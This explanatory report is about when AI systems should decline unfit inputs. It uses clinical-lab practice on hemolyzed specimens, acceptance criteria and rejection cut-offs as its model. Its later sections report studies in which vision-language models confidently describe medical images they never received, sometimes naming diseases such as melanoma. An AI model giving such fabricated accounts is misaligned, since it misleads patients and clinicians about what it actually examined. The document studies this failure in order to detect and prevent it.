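# When an AI system should refuse to process an input it cannot handle

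## What it means for an input to be unfit

An AI system abstains when it declines to give the output a user asked for, whether it rejects the input, asks for more information or passes the case to a person. A common reason to abstain is that the input is unfit. An input is unfit when nobody can rely on the system for the task because the input is missing, damaged, incomplete, of the wrong kind or outside what the developers tested. Clinical laboratories have faced the same problem for decades, since their staff must decide which blood samples, drawn, labeled and sent by other people, are good enough to give a reliable result.

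A blood sample can give a falsely high potassium reading if its red cells have burst, which is called hemolysis. Red cells contain about 150 mmol/L of potassium, while the serum around them normally has 3.5 to 5.5. In *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples*, Ni, Zhu and colleagues (2020) calculate that the reading rises by about 1.5 mmol/L if 1% of the red cells burst. Hemolysis often happens while blood is being drawn, for instance through an unsuitable needle. For *When Hemolysis Misleads*, Dobrijević and Pastor (2026) split blood samples from 26 children into four portions each, left one portion alone and caused hemolysis in the others by pushing them back and forth through a needle two, four or eight times. This handling raised the median potassium reading from 4.08 to 4.96 mmol/L at the lowest grade of hemolysis and from 4.12 to 7.05 at the highest.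 The last figure is in the range that *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results*, an article on bedside testing, classes as severe potassium excess (above 6.5 to 7.0 mmol/L), which needs emergency treatment because it can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

When someone asks a model to read a medical image and the upload fails, the model receives only the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may then suggest melanoma from a skin picture it never received. The frontier models tested in the paper, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. The person who asked sees what looks like an ordinary diagnosis.

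### A bad specimen and a bad instrument

Laboratories divide their work into three phases. In the preanalytical phase, a doctor orders the test and the specimen is collected, labelled and taken to the laboratory. The analytical phase is the measurement. In the postanalytical phase, staff check and report the result, and a doctor acts on it. Šálek and Stejskal (2024), in *Pseudonormokalemia case report*, describe two such checks in their hospital laboratory. A biomedical scientist considers whether the condition of the specimen has affected the result, and then a specialist considers whether the result is clinically plausible.

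The same division fits an AI system reasonably well. Before the model runs, someone takes a photograph, crops it, uploads it and types a question. The model then computes an output, which software formats and a person reads. An unfit input is a preanalytical fault, even if nobody notices it until the report reaches a doctor.

Sometimes, though, every tube is fine and the instrument is at fault. To detect this, laboratories regularly run control samples, which are inputs with a known correct result. If a control's result is too far from the known value, under rules the laboratory set beforehand, staff reject the run and withhold all its results. Someone must then repair or recalibrate the instrument and measure the same tubes again, because drawing fresh blood from the patients would not fix the fault.

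An AI system can also make a good input unfit before the model receives it. Suppose a software update shrinks every scan on its way to the model. The scans were sharp when the hospital sent them, and the update would shrink any replacement too. Rejecting scans one at a time is therefore the wrong remedy, and a check that examines them before they are shrunk will pass them all.

### Reasons to abstain

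The reasons an AI system might have for abstaining call for different repairs, which is the main practical point of telling them apart.

| Reason | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Absent input | The scan did not upload | Send it again |
| Damaged input | The scan is blurred or cut off | Take a new one |
| Wrong type or wrong item | A knee X-ray in place of a chest X-ray, or another patient's chest X-ray | Find the right one |
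| Outside the tested range | A child's scan, for a model that developers tested only on adults | Use a system with evidence on children, or a person |
| Information missing from the request | A dose per kilogram, with no body weight | Ask for the weight |
| Fit input that the model finds hard, or lacks the knowledge to answer | A clear scan of a disease the model often confuses with another | Use a better model or an expert |

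A wrong input is harder to catch than a missing one. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) showed models the same question with its proper image, an all-black image, a real image of the same kind from another question, and an image from a different field. People also had trouble with the same-kind substitutes. Two annotators who judged the models' answers disagreed on 46 of 140 of these cases, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image.

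An input can be sharp, complete and correctly labeled but still fall outside the tested range. Such an input is called out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data on which the developers trained and tested the model. A more familiar problem is a request that lacks necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out. More than one film has that name, and adding "2006" settles which one the user means.

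An input that is fit but too hard for the model differs from an unfit input because the fault lies in the model. If the sender provides a good scan and the model gets it wrong, a second, equally good scan will probably get an equally bad answer. Another model or a specialist might read the first scan without difficulty.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, distinguishes novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, where the model has not captured the true relation between input and answer. A filter placed in front of the model can catch novelty, since it only has to compare the input with the training set. Ambiguity rejection usually requires information from the model itself, such as its confidence in the answer.

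The survey's two categories don't exactly match the table. Ambiguity rejection includes cases where the available facts leave the answer open, which more information would resolve, but also cases where the model is too simple for the pattern. *CHASE* (2026) points out that a single confidence score does not show whether the doubt comes from ordinary prediction error, unfamiliar data or insufficient evidence. A clinic that sees only "confidence: 40%" cannot tell whether to retake the picture or call a specialist.

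Missing knowledge can be hard to distinguish from a fault in the question. Itai and colleagues illustrate missing knowledge with a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. More knowledge would not supply an author, so the problem seems to lie more in the question than in the model's ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues put questions with false premises in a separate category. A question about events after the model's training is a clearer example of missing knowledge, because it has an answer that a model with newer information could give.

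### Harmful requests

Much of the literature also counts refusing harmful requests as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups the reasons to abstain under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) expresses the same scheme as three questions: is the question answerable at all, can this model answer it correctly, and should the model answer it?

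Whether the model *should* answer a request has little to do with whether the input is fit. For example, Itai and colleagues treat a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock as harmful, but nothing in the request is missing or damaged, and the model may know the subject well. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They reserve "safety refusal" for requests that a model declines because they are harmful, even where it could comply, and "epistemic abstention" for cases where it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer.

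Counting refusals of unfit inputs together with safety refusals makes measurements hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose from images that did not exist, and they counted replies that identified the image as missing, refusals on safety grounds and empty replies in a single category. The combined count cannot show how often the model detected the missing image.

### Four outcomes

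An input is either fit or unfit, and the system either accepts or rejects it.

| | System accepts | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit input** | Correct acceptance (the answer may still be wrong, if the case is hard) | False rejection |
| **Unfit input** | Missed rejection | Correct rejection |

A false rejection turns away an input that the system would have handled correctly. The term also covers needlessly stopping a system that is working properly. False rejections can do serious harm. *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome* retells a case from Islam and colleagues, in which a patient had acute kidney failure and a disease that bursts red cells inside the body. The patient's potassium really was dangerously high, but the analyzer automatically blocked the result because the blood was grossly hemolyzed, and the laboratory and the doctors did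 not talk to each other. Dialysis started late, and the patient died after a cardiac arrest. This is a single case reported second-hand, and the lack of communication seems as much to blame as the blocking rule, but it shows that rejection is not automatically the safe choice.

A missed rejection is the acceptance of an unfit input, whether or not the output turns out wrong. Wu (2024), in *The importance of hemolysis detection among neonates for interpretation of potassium results*, describes how this happens with newborns. Bedside blood gas analyzers cannot detect hemolysis, so they process a hemolyzed sample like any other. If hemolysis raises a low potassium result into the normal range, nobody has a reason to recheck it. That would be a silent failure, a wrong output that gives the user no sign of a problem.

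An unfit input can still get a right answer by luck. At the lightest grade of hemolysis in Dobrijević and Pastor's experiment, the median reading was almost 0.9 mmol/L too high but still within the normal range, so a doctor would often have drawn the right conclusion from an unfit sample. Ahmed and colleagues found something similar with images. On 46% of their questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That count is generous because only one model had to be right, but it means that accuracy alone can hide many missed rejections.

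A right answer counts as a fault if the model guessed it from the question rather than reading it from the image. Such guesses tend to be right for typical patients and wrong for unusual ones, who are the people the scan was for. Ahmed and colleagues therefore train models to decline when the image does not support the question, however likely a guess is to succeed.

Silent failures can also occur when the input is fit. For example, a model can misread a good scan with no sign of the error in its output.

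A middle course between accepting and rejecting an input is to issue the result with a statement of what may be wrong with it and in which direction. Šálek and Stejskal report a 50-year-old man with sepsis whose serum potassium was measured at 4.0 mmol/L, which is normal. The sample showed no hemolysis, but his platelet count was very high, and platelets can release potassium as blood clots. Following its policy, the laboratory added a comment to the report recommending a second measurement in plasma, which does not clot. The plasma result was 2.9 mmol/L, well below normal. Without the comment, the error would very likely have gone unnoticed.

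Definitions of abstention vary. Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer that expresses uncertainty or includes caveats as an abstention, so a system that adds a warning to every answer could score well on their benchmark without withholding any.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk describe how a system that can abstain performs overall. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) credits the definitions to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

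Suppose a system receives ten scans, seven fit and three unfit. It rejects one of the fit scans and one of the unfit ones, and answers the other eight without any warnings. Of the six fit scans it answers, it gets five right and misreads one hard case. Of the two unfit scans it answers, it gets one wrong and one right by luck.

Coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Two of the eight answers are wrong, so selective risk is 2/8, or 25%. The system made one false rejection, two missed rejections and two silent failures. Only one scan is both a missed rejection and a silent failure.

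Dividing the errors by all ten scans gives 20% instead. Traub, Bungert and colleagues call this the generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). It equals coverage times selective risk (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). The 25% is relevant to a patient who already has an answer, and the 20% to a hospital that wants to know how many of the scans it sends in will end in an undetected error.

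Selective risk means little without coverage. If the system answered only the easiest of the ten scans and got it right, its selective risk would be zero, but it would be nearly useless. Neither measure counts the lucky answer as a fault. To count such answers, testers need a challenge set, which is a test set of fit and deliberately unfit inputs, with each input labeled as fit or unfit.

### Fit for what?

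Whether an input is fit depends on the task. For blood tests on one Siemens analyzer, *Determination of hemolysis index thresholds for biochemical tests on Siemens Advia 2400* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) puts the highest acceptable hemolysis index, the instrument's measure of burst red blood cells, at 4.07 for potassium and 501.8 for sodium. A sample that is unfit for measuring potassium may therefore still be fit for measuring sodium.

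Whether an input is unfit for an AI system also depends on the task. A photograph of the back of an eye may be too blurred for a diagnosis but clear enough to show whether it is the left or right eye. The question about the dog doesn't include enough information to calculate a dose in milligrams, but it includes enough for the system to explain how to calculate one. Acceptance criteria, the written conditions an input must meet before anyone may release its result, must therefore specify the task as well as the input.

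## Writing the acceptance criteria

Hospital laboratories write their acceptance criteria as lists, which the people who collect specimens can check beforehand. For example, VCU Department of Pathology's *Specimen Acceptability Criteria* (2026) lets the laboratory at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital reject a specimen that leaks, has a missing or wrong label, arrives in a broken container or at the wrong temperature, or contains too little material for the test. The laboratory may also reject a specimen with a missing or unclear order.

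The list gives no general limit for a specimen's age or for hemolysis. It marks both as "test dependent", so those limits belong with the individual tests. For example, *Potassium (serum)*, from the British hospital group University Hospitals Sussex, treats samples as unsuitable if they arrive more than 8 hours after the blood draw.

Some entries on VCU's list have little to do with accuracy. A needle still attached to the specimen is a danger to staff, and a missing signature is a fault in the paperwork. Another entry covers specimens from several patients in one transport bag, where the laboratory can't be sure that each tube carries the right label. Under the same list, a pathology resident can approve a faulty specimen that can't be collected again, such as spinal fluid.

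Most of these entries have a counterpart in AI. The table shows what a hospital might write for a model that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. The limits are invented.

| Laboratory criterion | Possible criterion for the X-ray model |
|---|---|
| The label matches the order | The name and birth date in the file match the request |
| Right kind of specimen | The image shows an adult's wrist |
| Right container | The file comes straight from the X-ray system and is not a photograph of a screen |
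| Enough volume | There are two views, each at least 1,500 pixels tall |
| No clots | The whole file opens, and no part of the wrist is cut off |
| Not too old | A technician took the X-ray within the last 24 hours |
| Proper transport | No software has shrunk or compressed the image on the way |
| Clear order | The request asks about a fracture |

Two people who apply a criterion to the same input should reach the same verdict, so a criterion should be, for example, "at least 1,500 pixels tall" rather than "good image quality."

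### How often laboratories reject specimens

*Haematology specimen acceptability* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which Chinese hospital laboratories registered every hematology specimen (mainly for blood counts) they rejected in July 2017. The 580 laboratories with usable answers received 10,181,036 tubes and rejected 11,447, or 0.11%. Clotting caused 57.2% of the rejections. An anticoagulant in the tube should keep the blood liquid so that an analyzer can count the cells, but it fails if nobody mixes the tube properly. Too little blood accounted for another 14.0%, and hemolysis (burst red blood cells) for 2.7%.

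A Saudi hospital laboratory had a far higher rate, rejecting 35,476 of 905,018 test orders (3.92%) over 25 months, according to Arain, Alhawil and colleagues (2026) in *Partitioning All-Cause Pre-Analytical Laboratory Rejections*. They classified a recorded reason as operational, such as a reagent shortage or a computer failure, if the laboratory would have rejected even a perfectly collected and handled specimen. Excluding operational rejections left 19,981, or 2.21% of orders.

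The Saudi and Chinese rejection rates can't be compared directly, so the twentyfold difference doesn't mean the Saudi specimens were twenty times worse. Ye and colleagues counted tubes, while Arain and colleagues counted test orders, and one tube can serve several orders. Suppose a laboratory receives 99 tubes with one order each and one tube with eleven. If it rejects only the tube with eleven, it rejects 1% of its tubes but 10% of its orders.

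The Saudi audit also covered twelve laboratory sections, including chemistry, where hemolysis was the leading problem. In hematology alone the rejection rate was 1.83%, still about sixteen times the Chinese figure. Clotting caused 61.7% of those rejections, close to its share in China, so the two sets of laboratories seem to reject blood counts for similar reasons. Part of the remaining gap may come from record-keeping. The Saudi data came from the hospital's computer system, whereas 45% of the Chinese laboratories kept their records only on paper, and some participants believed they had missed rejections. Criteria also differed among the Chinese laboratories.

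A low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of good specimens. Nine of the Chinese laboratories had no written criteria, and their median rejection rate was 0.04%, compared with 0.09% at the others. The difference could be due to chance, but a lower rate is what one would expect if laboratories without criteria overlook more faults.

The choice of denominator matters within a single laboratory too. *Can Time Determine Preanalytical Quality?* (Dündar, Özbek and colleagues, 2026) covers an Istanbul hospital that rejected 0.79% of its specimens. It reports clotted specimens as a share of whole-blood and plasma specimens only, leaving out serum because laboratories obtain it by letting blood clot. An AI operator should likewise report failed uploads as a share of the requests that were meant to include a file.

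The Saudi log contained 98 differently worded reasons for rejection. Arain and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to help sort them into categories before counting them. An AI operator can avoid this sorting by giving each acceptance criterion a fixed reason code from the start, with separate codes for requests that failed because a server was down.

### Four levels of hemolysis

An entry such as "hemolysis (test dependent)" still needs numbers. In *Practical recommendations for managing hemolyzed samples in clinical chemistry testing*, Lippi and Cadamuro describe the recommendations that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) issued in 2018 for setting them. The analyzer estimates how much hemoglobin, the red pigment of blood cells, has escaped into the serum or plasma. For each test, the laboratory works out how much that amount of hemolysis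 would distort the result and compares this bias with two limits.

Bias above the lower, analytical limit exceeds the error that the laboratory tolerates in its own measurements. Bias above the upper, clinical limit is large enough to look like a real change in the patient.

| Hemolysis | What the laboratory releases | What the report tells the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Bias below the analytical limit | The result | Nothing extra |
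| Bias between the two limits | The result | Hemolysis may have raised (or lowered) the value; consider a new sample |
| Bias above the clinical limit | No result for this test, but results for tests that hemolysis affects less | Hemolysis is too severe for this test; consider a new sample |
| Free hemoglobin of 10 g/L or more | No clinical chemistry results at all | The specimen is hemolyzed; consider a new sample |

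A result between the two limits is a qualified result. Lippi and Cadamuro argue for releasing it because withholding it can do more harm than a small error. Their main example is potassium. A doctor who isn't told about an abnormal level in a mildly hemolyzed sample may treat a dangerous condition too late. The comment released with the result should always give the direction of the bias. Where doctors tend to overlook comments, Lippi and Cadamuro suggest printing "see comment" in place of the number and putting the number inside the comment. A designer could do the same with an AI system's warnings.

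The limit of 10 g/L has a different basis from the other two. Most studies of hemolysis stopped at that concentration, so nobody knows how large the errors are above it. Specimens above the limit are outside the tested range, as a child's scan would be for a model tested only on adults. The summary of the recommendations calls for withholding all results at 10 g/L or more, while the detailed rule applies only above 10 g/L. A programmer has to choose between the two, although the choice will affect few patients.

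### The limits for potassium

For the clinical limit, the EFLM recommends the reference change value (RCV). This is the smallest percentage difference between two results from the same person that chance variation is unlikely to explain:

RCV = √2 × Z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the analytical variation, which is how much the results scatter when a laboratory measures one sample repeatedly. CV_I is the within-person variation, which is how much a person's level naturally moves around its usual value. Both are standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the mean. The two kinds of variation are independent, so their squares add. The √2 accounts for comparing two results, each with its own variation. Z sets the confidence level. Chance alone produces a difference larger than the RCV in 5% of pairs when Z = 1.96, and in 1% when Z = 2.58.

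For potassium, *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* gives an analytical variation of 1.40% and a within-person variation of 4.60%. The calculation is:

√(1.40² + 4.60²) = √23.12 ≈ 4.81

√2 × 1.96 × 4.81 ≈ 13.3%

If a patient's potassium is usually 4.0 mmol/L, 13.3% is about 0.5 mmol/L.

The RCV depends heavily on Z. At Z = 2.58, the RCV for potassium rises to about 17.5%. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses this stricter Z for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, to keep false rejections at 1% or less, and gets an RCV of 19%. With Z = 1.96, the same data would give about 15%. A higher Z therefore reduces false rejections but lets larger errors through, and a laboratory can't use the formula to decide which is worse.

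The analytical limit for potassium could be 7.4%, which *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection* uses as the total error allowed under the minimum (least strict) quality standard. Combining this limit with the RCV of 13.3% gives a complete rule, though only as an illustration, since the figures come from different laboratories. If hemolysis has raised potassium by less than 7.4%, the laboratory releases the result without a comment. From 7.4% to 13.3% it adds a comment, and above 13.3% it withholds the result. For a patient whose true value is 4.0 mmol/L, the laboratory would add a comment from a reading of about 4.3 and withhold the result above about 4.5.

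Lippi and Cadamuro regard errors below the RCV as unlikely to lead to the wrong treatment. This seems too optimistic for patients near the edge of the normal range. If a patient's true potassium is 3.1 mmol/L, which is low, and hemolysis raises the measured value by 13%, the result is 3.5, just inside the normal range. Only the comment then gives the doctor a reason to test again.

The RCV is also less protective than it looks, because a biased result still varies by chance. If the bias is just below 13.3%, the result will differ from the patient's previous one by more than 13.3% almost half the time, even though the patient has not changed.

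Natural variation also differs between groups of people. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues, 2026) reports weekly potassium measurements over 12 weeks in healthy people and in hemodialysis patients, whose blood a machine cleans because their kidneys have failed. Within-person variation was 4.0% in the healthy group and 6.8% in the patients. Combined with the study's analytical variation, those figures give RCVs of about 15% and 21%. Some of the variation may be due to hemolysis, which the analyzer could not detect.

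A laboratory that followed the formula would then tolerate larger errors in dialysis patients, even though their kidneys can't remove excess potassium and a misleading result could be especially dangerous. The RCV measures how large a change must be for a doctor to distinguish it from chance, not how harmful an error would be, so a laboratory may have good reason to choose a tighter limit.

### Measuring, correcting and borrowing limits

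Laboratory staff used to judge hemolysis by looking at the color of the serum. Lippi and Cadamuro strongly discourage this because people judge the color inaccurately and disagree about how hemolyzed a sample is and whether to report its results. An analyzer can measure every sample cheaply and without delay, and software can then apply the same rule each time. Laboratories without such an analyzer should at least compare each sample with a color chart. Lippi and Cadamuro also want laboratories to run control samples for the hemolysis measurement, since the instrument used to decide which results to release can drift.

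Staff still judge some specimens by eye. In the Istanbul hospital, technicians reject specimens with visible hemolysis on arrival, but when the analyzer detects hemolysis later, the laboratory usually releases the result with a comment. So the laboratory's response may depend partly on whether a technician or the analyzer detects the hemolysis.

Lippi and Cadamuro advise strongly against using a formula to subtract the error and report a corrected value, even if the analyzer can measure hemolysis. The relation between hemolysis and error varies from person to person, and depends on the size of the red cells and on what burst them. The experiment that used the 7.4% limit seems to support correction, because it found a correlation of 0.985 between the hemolysis index and the percentage rise in potassium. But its samples came from 18 healthy volunteers and were all drawn repeatedly through a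 fine needle, so they would show little of that variation. A corrected number also looks like any other number, so a bad correction would be a silent failure.

If a developer sharpens a blurred scan before giving it to an AI model, the sharper appearance isn't evidence that the diagnosis will be right. The sharpening software may restore a fracture line, but it may also remove one or draw one that was never there. A developer who wants to use it should test the software and the model together on scans with known answers.

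Another shortcut is to copy the manufacturer's limits. Lippi and Cadamuro allow this where such limits exist, but Vrtaric, Miler and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hemolysis index. Can we uncritically trust manufacturer declarations?* that laboratories must check the limits themselves. They compared five manufacturers' declarations for 72 chemistry tests with a standard guideline, which expects results at two concentrations of the substance being measured. Siemens did best, giving both for 46 of 71 tests, while BioSystems gave no concentrations. Many declarations didn't explain what counted as a significant error, or used an arbitrary figure such as 10%.

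A laboratory also cannot borrow a limit from a different test, as the gap between potassium and sodium showed. Hemolysis can affect even similar tests very differently. LDH and AST are both enzymes that doctors measure to look for tissue damage, but in the experiment by Dobrijević and Pastor, the mildest category of hemolysis raised LDH by 90% on average and AST by 38%.

### Finding cut-offs for an AI system

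Laboratories find their own cut-offs by adding known amounts of hemolysis to good samples and measuring how far each result moves. A developer can do the same with an AI system:

1. Collect fit inputs with known correct answers.
2. Make copies with increasing amounts of one fault, such as blur, and keep the originals.
3. Decide how much extra error is tolerable and how much is unacceptable, before seeing the results.
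4. Run the system on every copy and find where the error passes each limit.
5. Repeat this for every task the system performs.

If the AI system outputs a number, such as the width of a tumor, the laboratory method applies almost unchanged. The developer can measure how far blur shifts the measured width, and can calculate an RCV from repeated scans of the same patients. The method is less direct when the answer is yes or no, because a single diagnosis can't be wrong by a percentage. The developer has to count how many answers become wrong across a large set of inputs.

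In this invented example, a hospital tests a model that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays and also reports whether the patient is wearing a cast. The hospital takes 1,000 sharp X-rays, half of them with a fracture, and blurs them in four steps. Before the test, it decides that an increase of up to 2 percentage points in the share of fractures missed is tolerable and that an increase of more than 7 points is unacceptable.

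| Blur (pixels) | Missed fractures, of 500 | False alarms, of 500 | Wrong about the cast, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 (5.0%) | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 27 (5.4%) | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 33 (6.6%) | 29 | 11 |
| 3 | 45 (9.0%) | 31 | 10 |
| 4 | 80 (16.0%) | 30 | 12 |

At 2 pixels of blur, the model misses 1.6 percentage points more fractures than at zero, an increase that looks tolerable but is based on only a few X-rays. Suppose the model misses ten fractures that it had found in the sharp images, and finds two that it had missed. With such small numbers, the true increase could plausibly be as high as 3 points, so a cautious hospital would set the lower cut-off at 1 pixel or test more X-rays. At 3 pixels the increase is 4 points, and it should stay below 7 with a similar allowance for chance. At 4 pixels it is 11 points, which is clearly unacceptable.

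The hospital would then release fracture readings without comment up to 1 pixel of blur, add a comment between 1 and 3 pixels, and withhold them above 3. As in the laboratory, the comment can indicate which kind of error is likely. Blur makes this model miss fractures but hardly changes its false alarms, so the hospital should warn that the model may have overlooked a fracture, which is more useful than "Results may be inaccurate." The answer about the cast is as good at 4 pixels as at zero, so the hospital can release it throughout the tested range. Beyond 4 pixels, the hospital has no evidence about either task and should withhold both answers, for the same reason that laboratories stop at 10 g/L.

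Artificial faults may differ from real ones. Software usually blurs an image equally in all directions, while a patient's movement blurs it in one direction. Patients who can't keep still may also be in more pain and have worse fractures. The hospital can check its cut-offs against real cases in which a technician took a blurred X-ray and then a sharp one of the same wrist. Faults can also combine, so an X-ray that is slightly blurred and slightly too dark may be unfit even though it meets both cut-offs.

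Lippi and Cadamuro say a laboratory can keep its cut-offs until it changes its reagents or instruments. For an AI system, the equivalent change is a new version of the model or of any software that prepares its inputs. A new version may tolerate more or less blur than the old one.

### Listing the questions a system can answer

Other AI systems answer questions about an organization's data, such as how many beds were free on a ward last night. A language model can write the database query that retrieves the figure, but it can also choose the wrong column and return a believable but wrong number. A user who can't read the query has no way to detect the error. In *Never the Number*, Zhelun Wu (2026) proposes that developers list in advance the kinds of question the system can answer and have it decline all others.

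Wu led development of such a system for sales staff at Apple between 2021 and 2024. Its list held a few thousand question templates with blanks for details such as the product, the city and the date. If a user typed only "sales", the system asked for more. The user might then add phones, a class of store and a city. Ordinary software checked whether these details filled the blanks of a template. If they did, the system wrote out the full question and asked the user to confirm it. A fixed program then turned the question into a query, and the database calculated the answer. A language model could help interpret the request and word the reply, but it did not help produce the number. If no template fitted, the system suggested the closest questions it could answer.

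Wu calls this structural abstention, in contrast to statistical abstention, where a system produces an answer and then estimates whether to trust it. Structural abstention needs no confidence score or cut-off, because the system cannot express a question outside the list. Developers can see what the system covers by reading the list, whereas they would have to test a language model to find out.

This design covers fewer questions, and someone has to write every template. Wu recommends it only where users accept answers as fact, the same kinds of question keep coming up, and a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal. It would frustrate an analyst whose questions are new each time and who can check the queries. It can also still fail silently, because a badly written template gives a wrong answer every time someone uses it, and a user may confirm a question without reading it carefully.

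There is little evidence for the design. The system ran for about two years, which shows that the approach is practical. But Wu publishes no accuracy figures and knows of no study that tests whether users notice more errors with this design. The team never counted how often the system answered, asked for details or declined, so its coverage is unknown. By the end, the company was moving to an AI agent that wrote its own queries and could answer a wider range of questions, though the database still did the arithmetic.

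A list of permitted questions also can't replace criteria for the input itself. Even if the X-ray hospital offered a form whose only option was "fracture in an adult wrist", someone could still upload a picture of an ankle.

### Legal duties

US federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments require laboratories to have and follow written procedures for labeling, storing, transporting, accepting and rejecting specimens. If a specimen fails the acceptance criteria, the test report must include information about its condition. The regulations leave the numerical limits to each laboratory.

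Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to include specifications for the input data in the instructions for use, where appropriate. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

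Article 13 doesn't require a provider to publish the error rate at each level of blur, or to make the system reject any input. A buyer who wants rejection cut-offs and the test results behind them should ask for them in the contract.

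## Checking the input before the model runs

Once a hospital has written its acceptance criteria, it needs software to apply them. Some checks, such as whether a file arrived, take little computation and are almost always right. Others need a model of their own and make mistakes. The software should run the simple, reliable checks first and stop at the first failure, so that fewer inputs reach the checks that need a model. Some later checks are also meaningless if an earlier one has failed. For example, a program that measures blur will return a score for a photograph of a cat, even though the score is no use to the hospital.

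For the model that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays, the order might be:

| Check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an image? | Count the files | Almost none |
| Is the file complete and readable? | Compare it with what the sender sent, then decode every pixel | The sender may have sent a damaged file |
| Is it the right kind of image, of the right patient? | Compare the details stored in the file with the request | Someone may have entered the wrong details |
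| Is it good enough? | Measure size and blur, or use a quality classifier | Even experts disagree about borderline images |
| Is it like the images in the tests? | Compare the model's internal features with those of its training images | Unfamiliar images aren't always hard, or familiar ones easy |

### Models that describe missing images

The first check can't be left to the model, because models often describe images they never received. Asadi and colleagues measured the average rate of more than 60% given earlier using Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and license plates. They sent the questions without images and without any hint that something was missing. GPT-5 then judged the replies, counting each one as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

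When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing detail. When asked about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a full report describing it as normal.

Mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Testers often use such instructions because the instructions improve accuracy when there is an image. A developer who adds one may therefore make missing images harder to detect.

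In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent image: a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered both. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this happens because images tend to enter training data when they show something noteworthy, so the model responds as if the missing image showed something abnormal. The test covered only one model, and asking for a "final diagnosis" may have made it more likely to name a disease.

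Each of these prompts also stated, falsely, that it had one attachment. Asadi and colleagues found that models pointed out missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. The false statement seemed to remove this advantage. A hospital's prompts could easily contain the same error if its software copies the number of attachments from the request form after an upload has failed.

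A model can score highly on image benchmarks without using the images. Four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A buyer can test for this by running an evaluation again without images. The prompt shouldn't mention that the images are missing, because GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess, which would hide part of the problem.

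Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The lower score probably understates the model's ability to interpret images, because deleting the questions that models guess correctly leaves those on which their guesses tend to be wrong.

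### Later tests and signs inside the model

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, with black or unrelated images instead of missing ones. They calculated the mirage rate over all inputs, a quarter of which had the right image, so it can't exceed 75%. Opus 4.8 produced mirages for 76% of the unfit inputs, Kimi K3 for 92% and GPT-5.4 for 97%.

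These figures are probably too high. The judge checked only whether the reply expressed uncertainty, so a model that correctly described an unrelated image could be counted as failing. When Ahmed and colleagues tested open models, failure rates ranged from 70% to 98% if the judge was given only the reply, and from 45% to 88% if it was also given a caption of the image.

The stronger models accepted far fewer unfit inputs when the prompt told them both to answer and to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. With that prompt, Opus 4.8 accepted 15% of the unfit inputs and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. BLIP-2, an older and weaker model, still accepted all of them.

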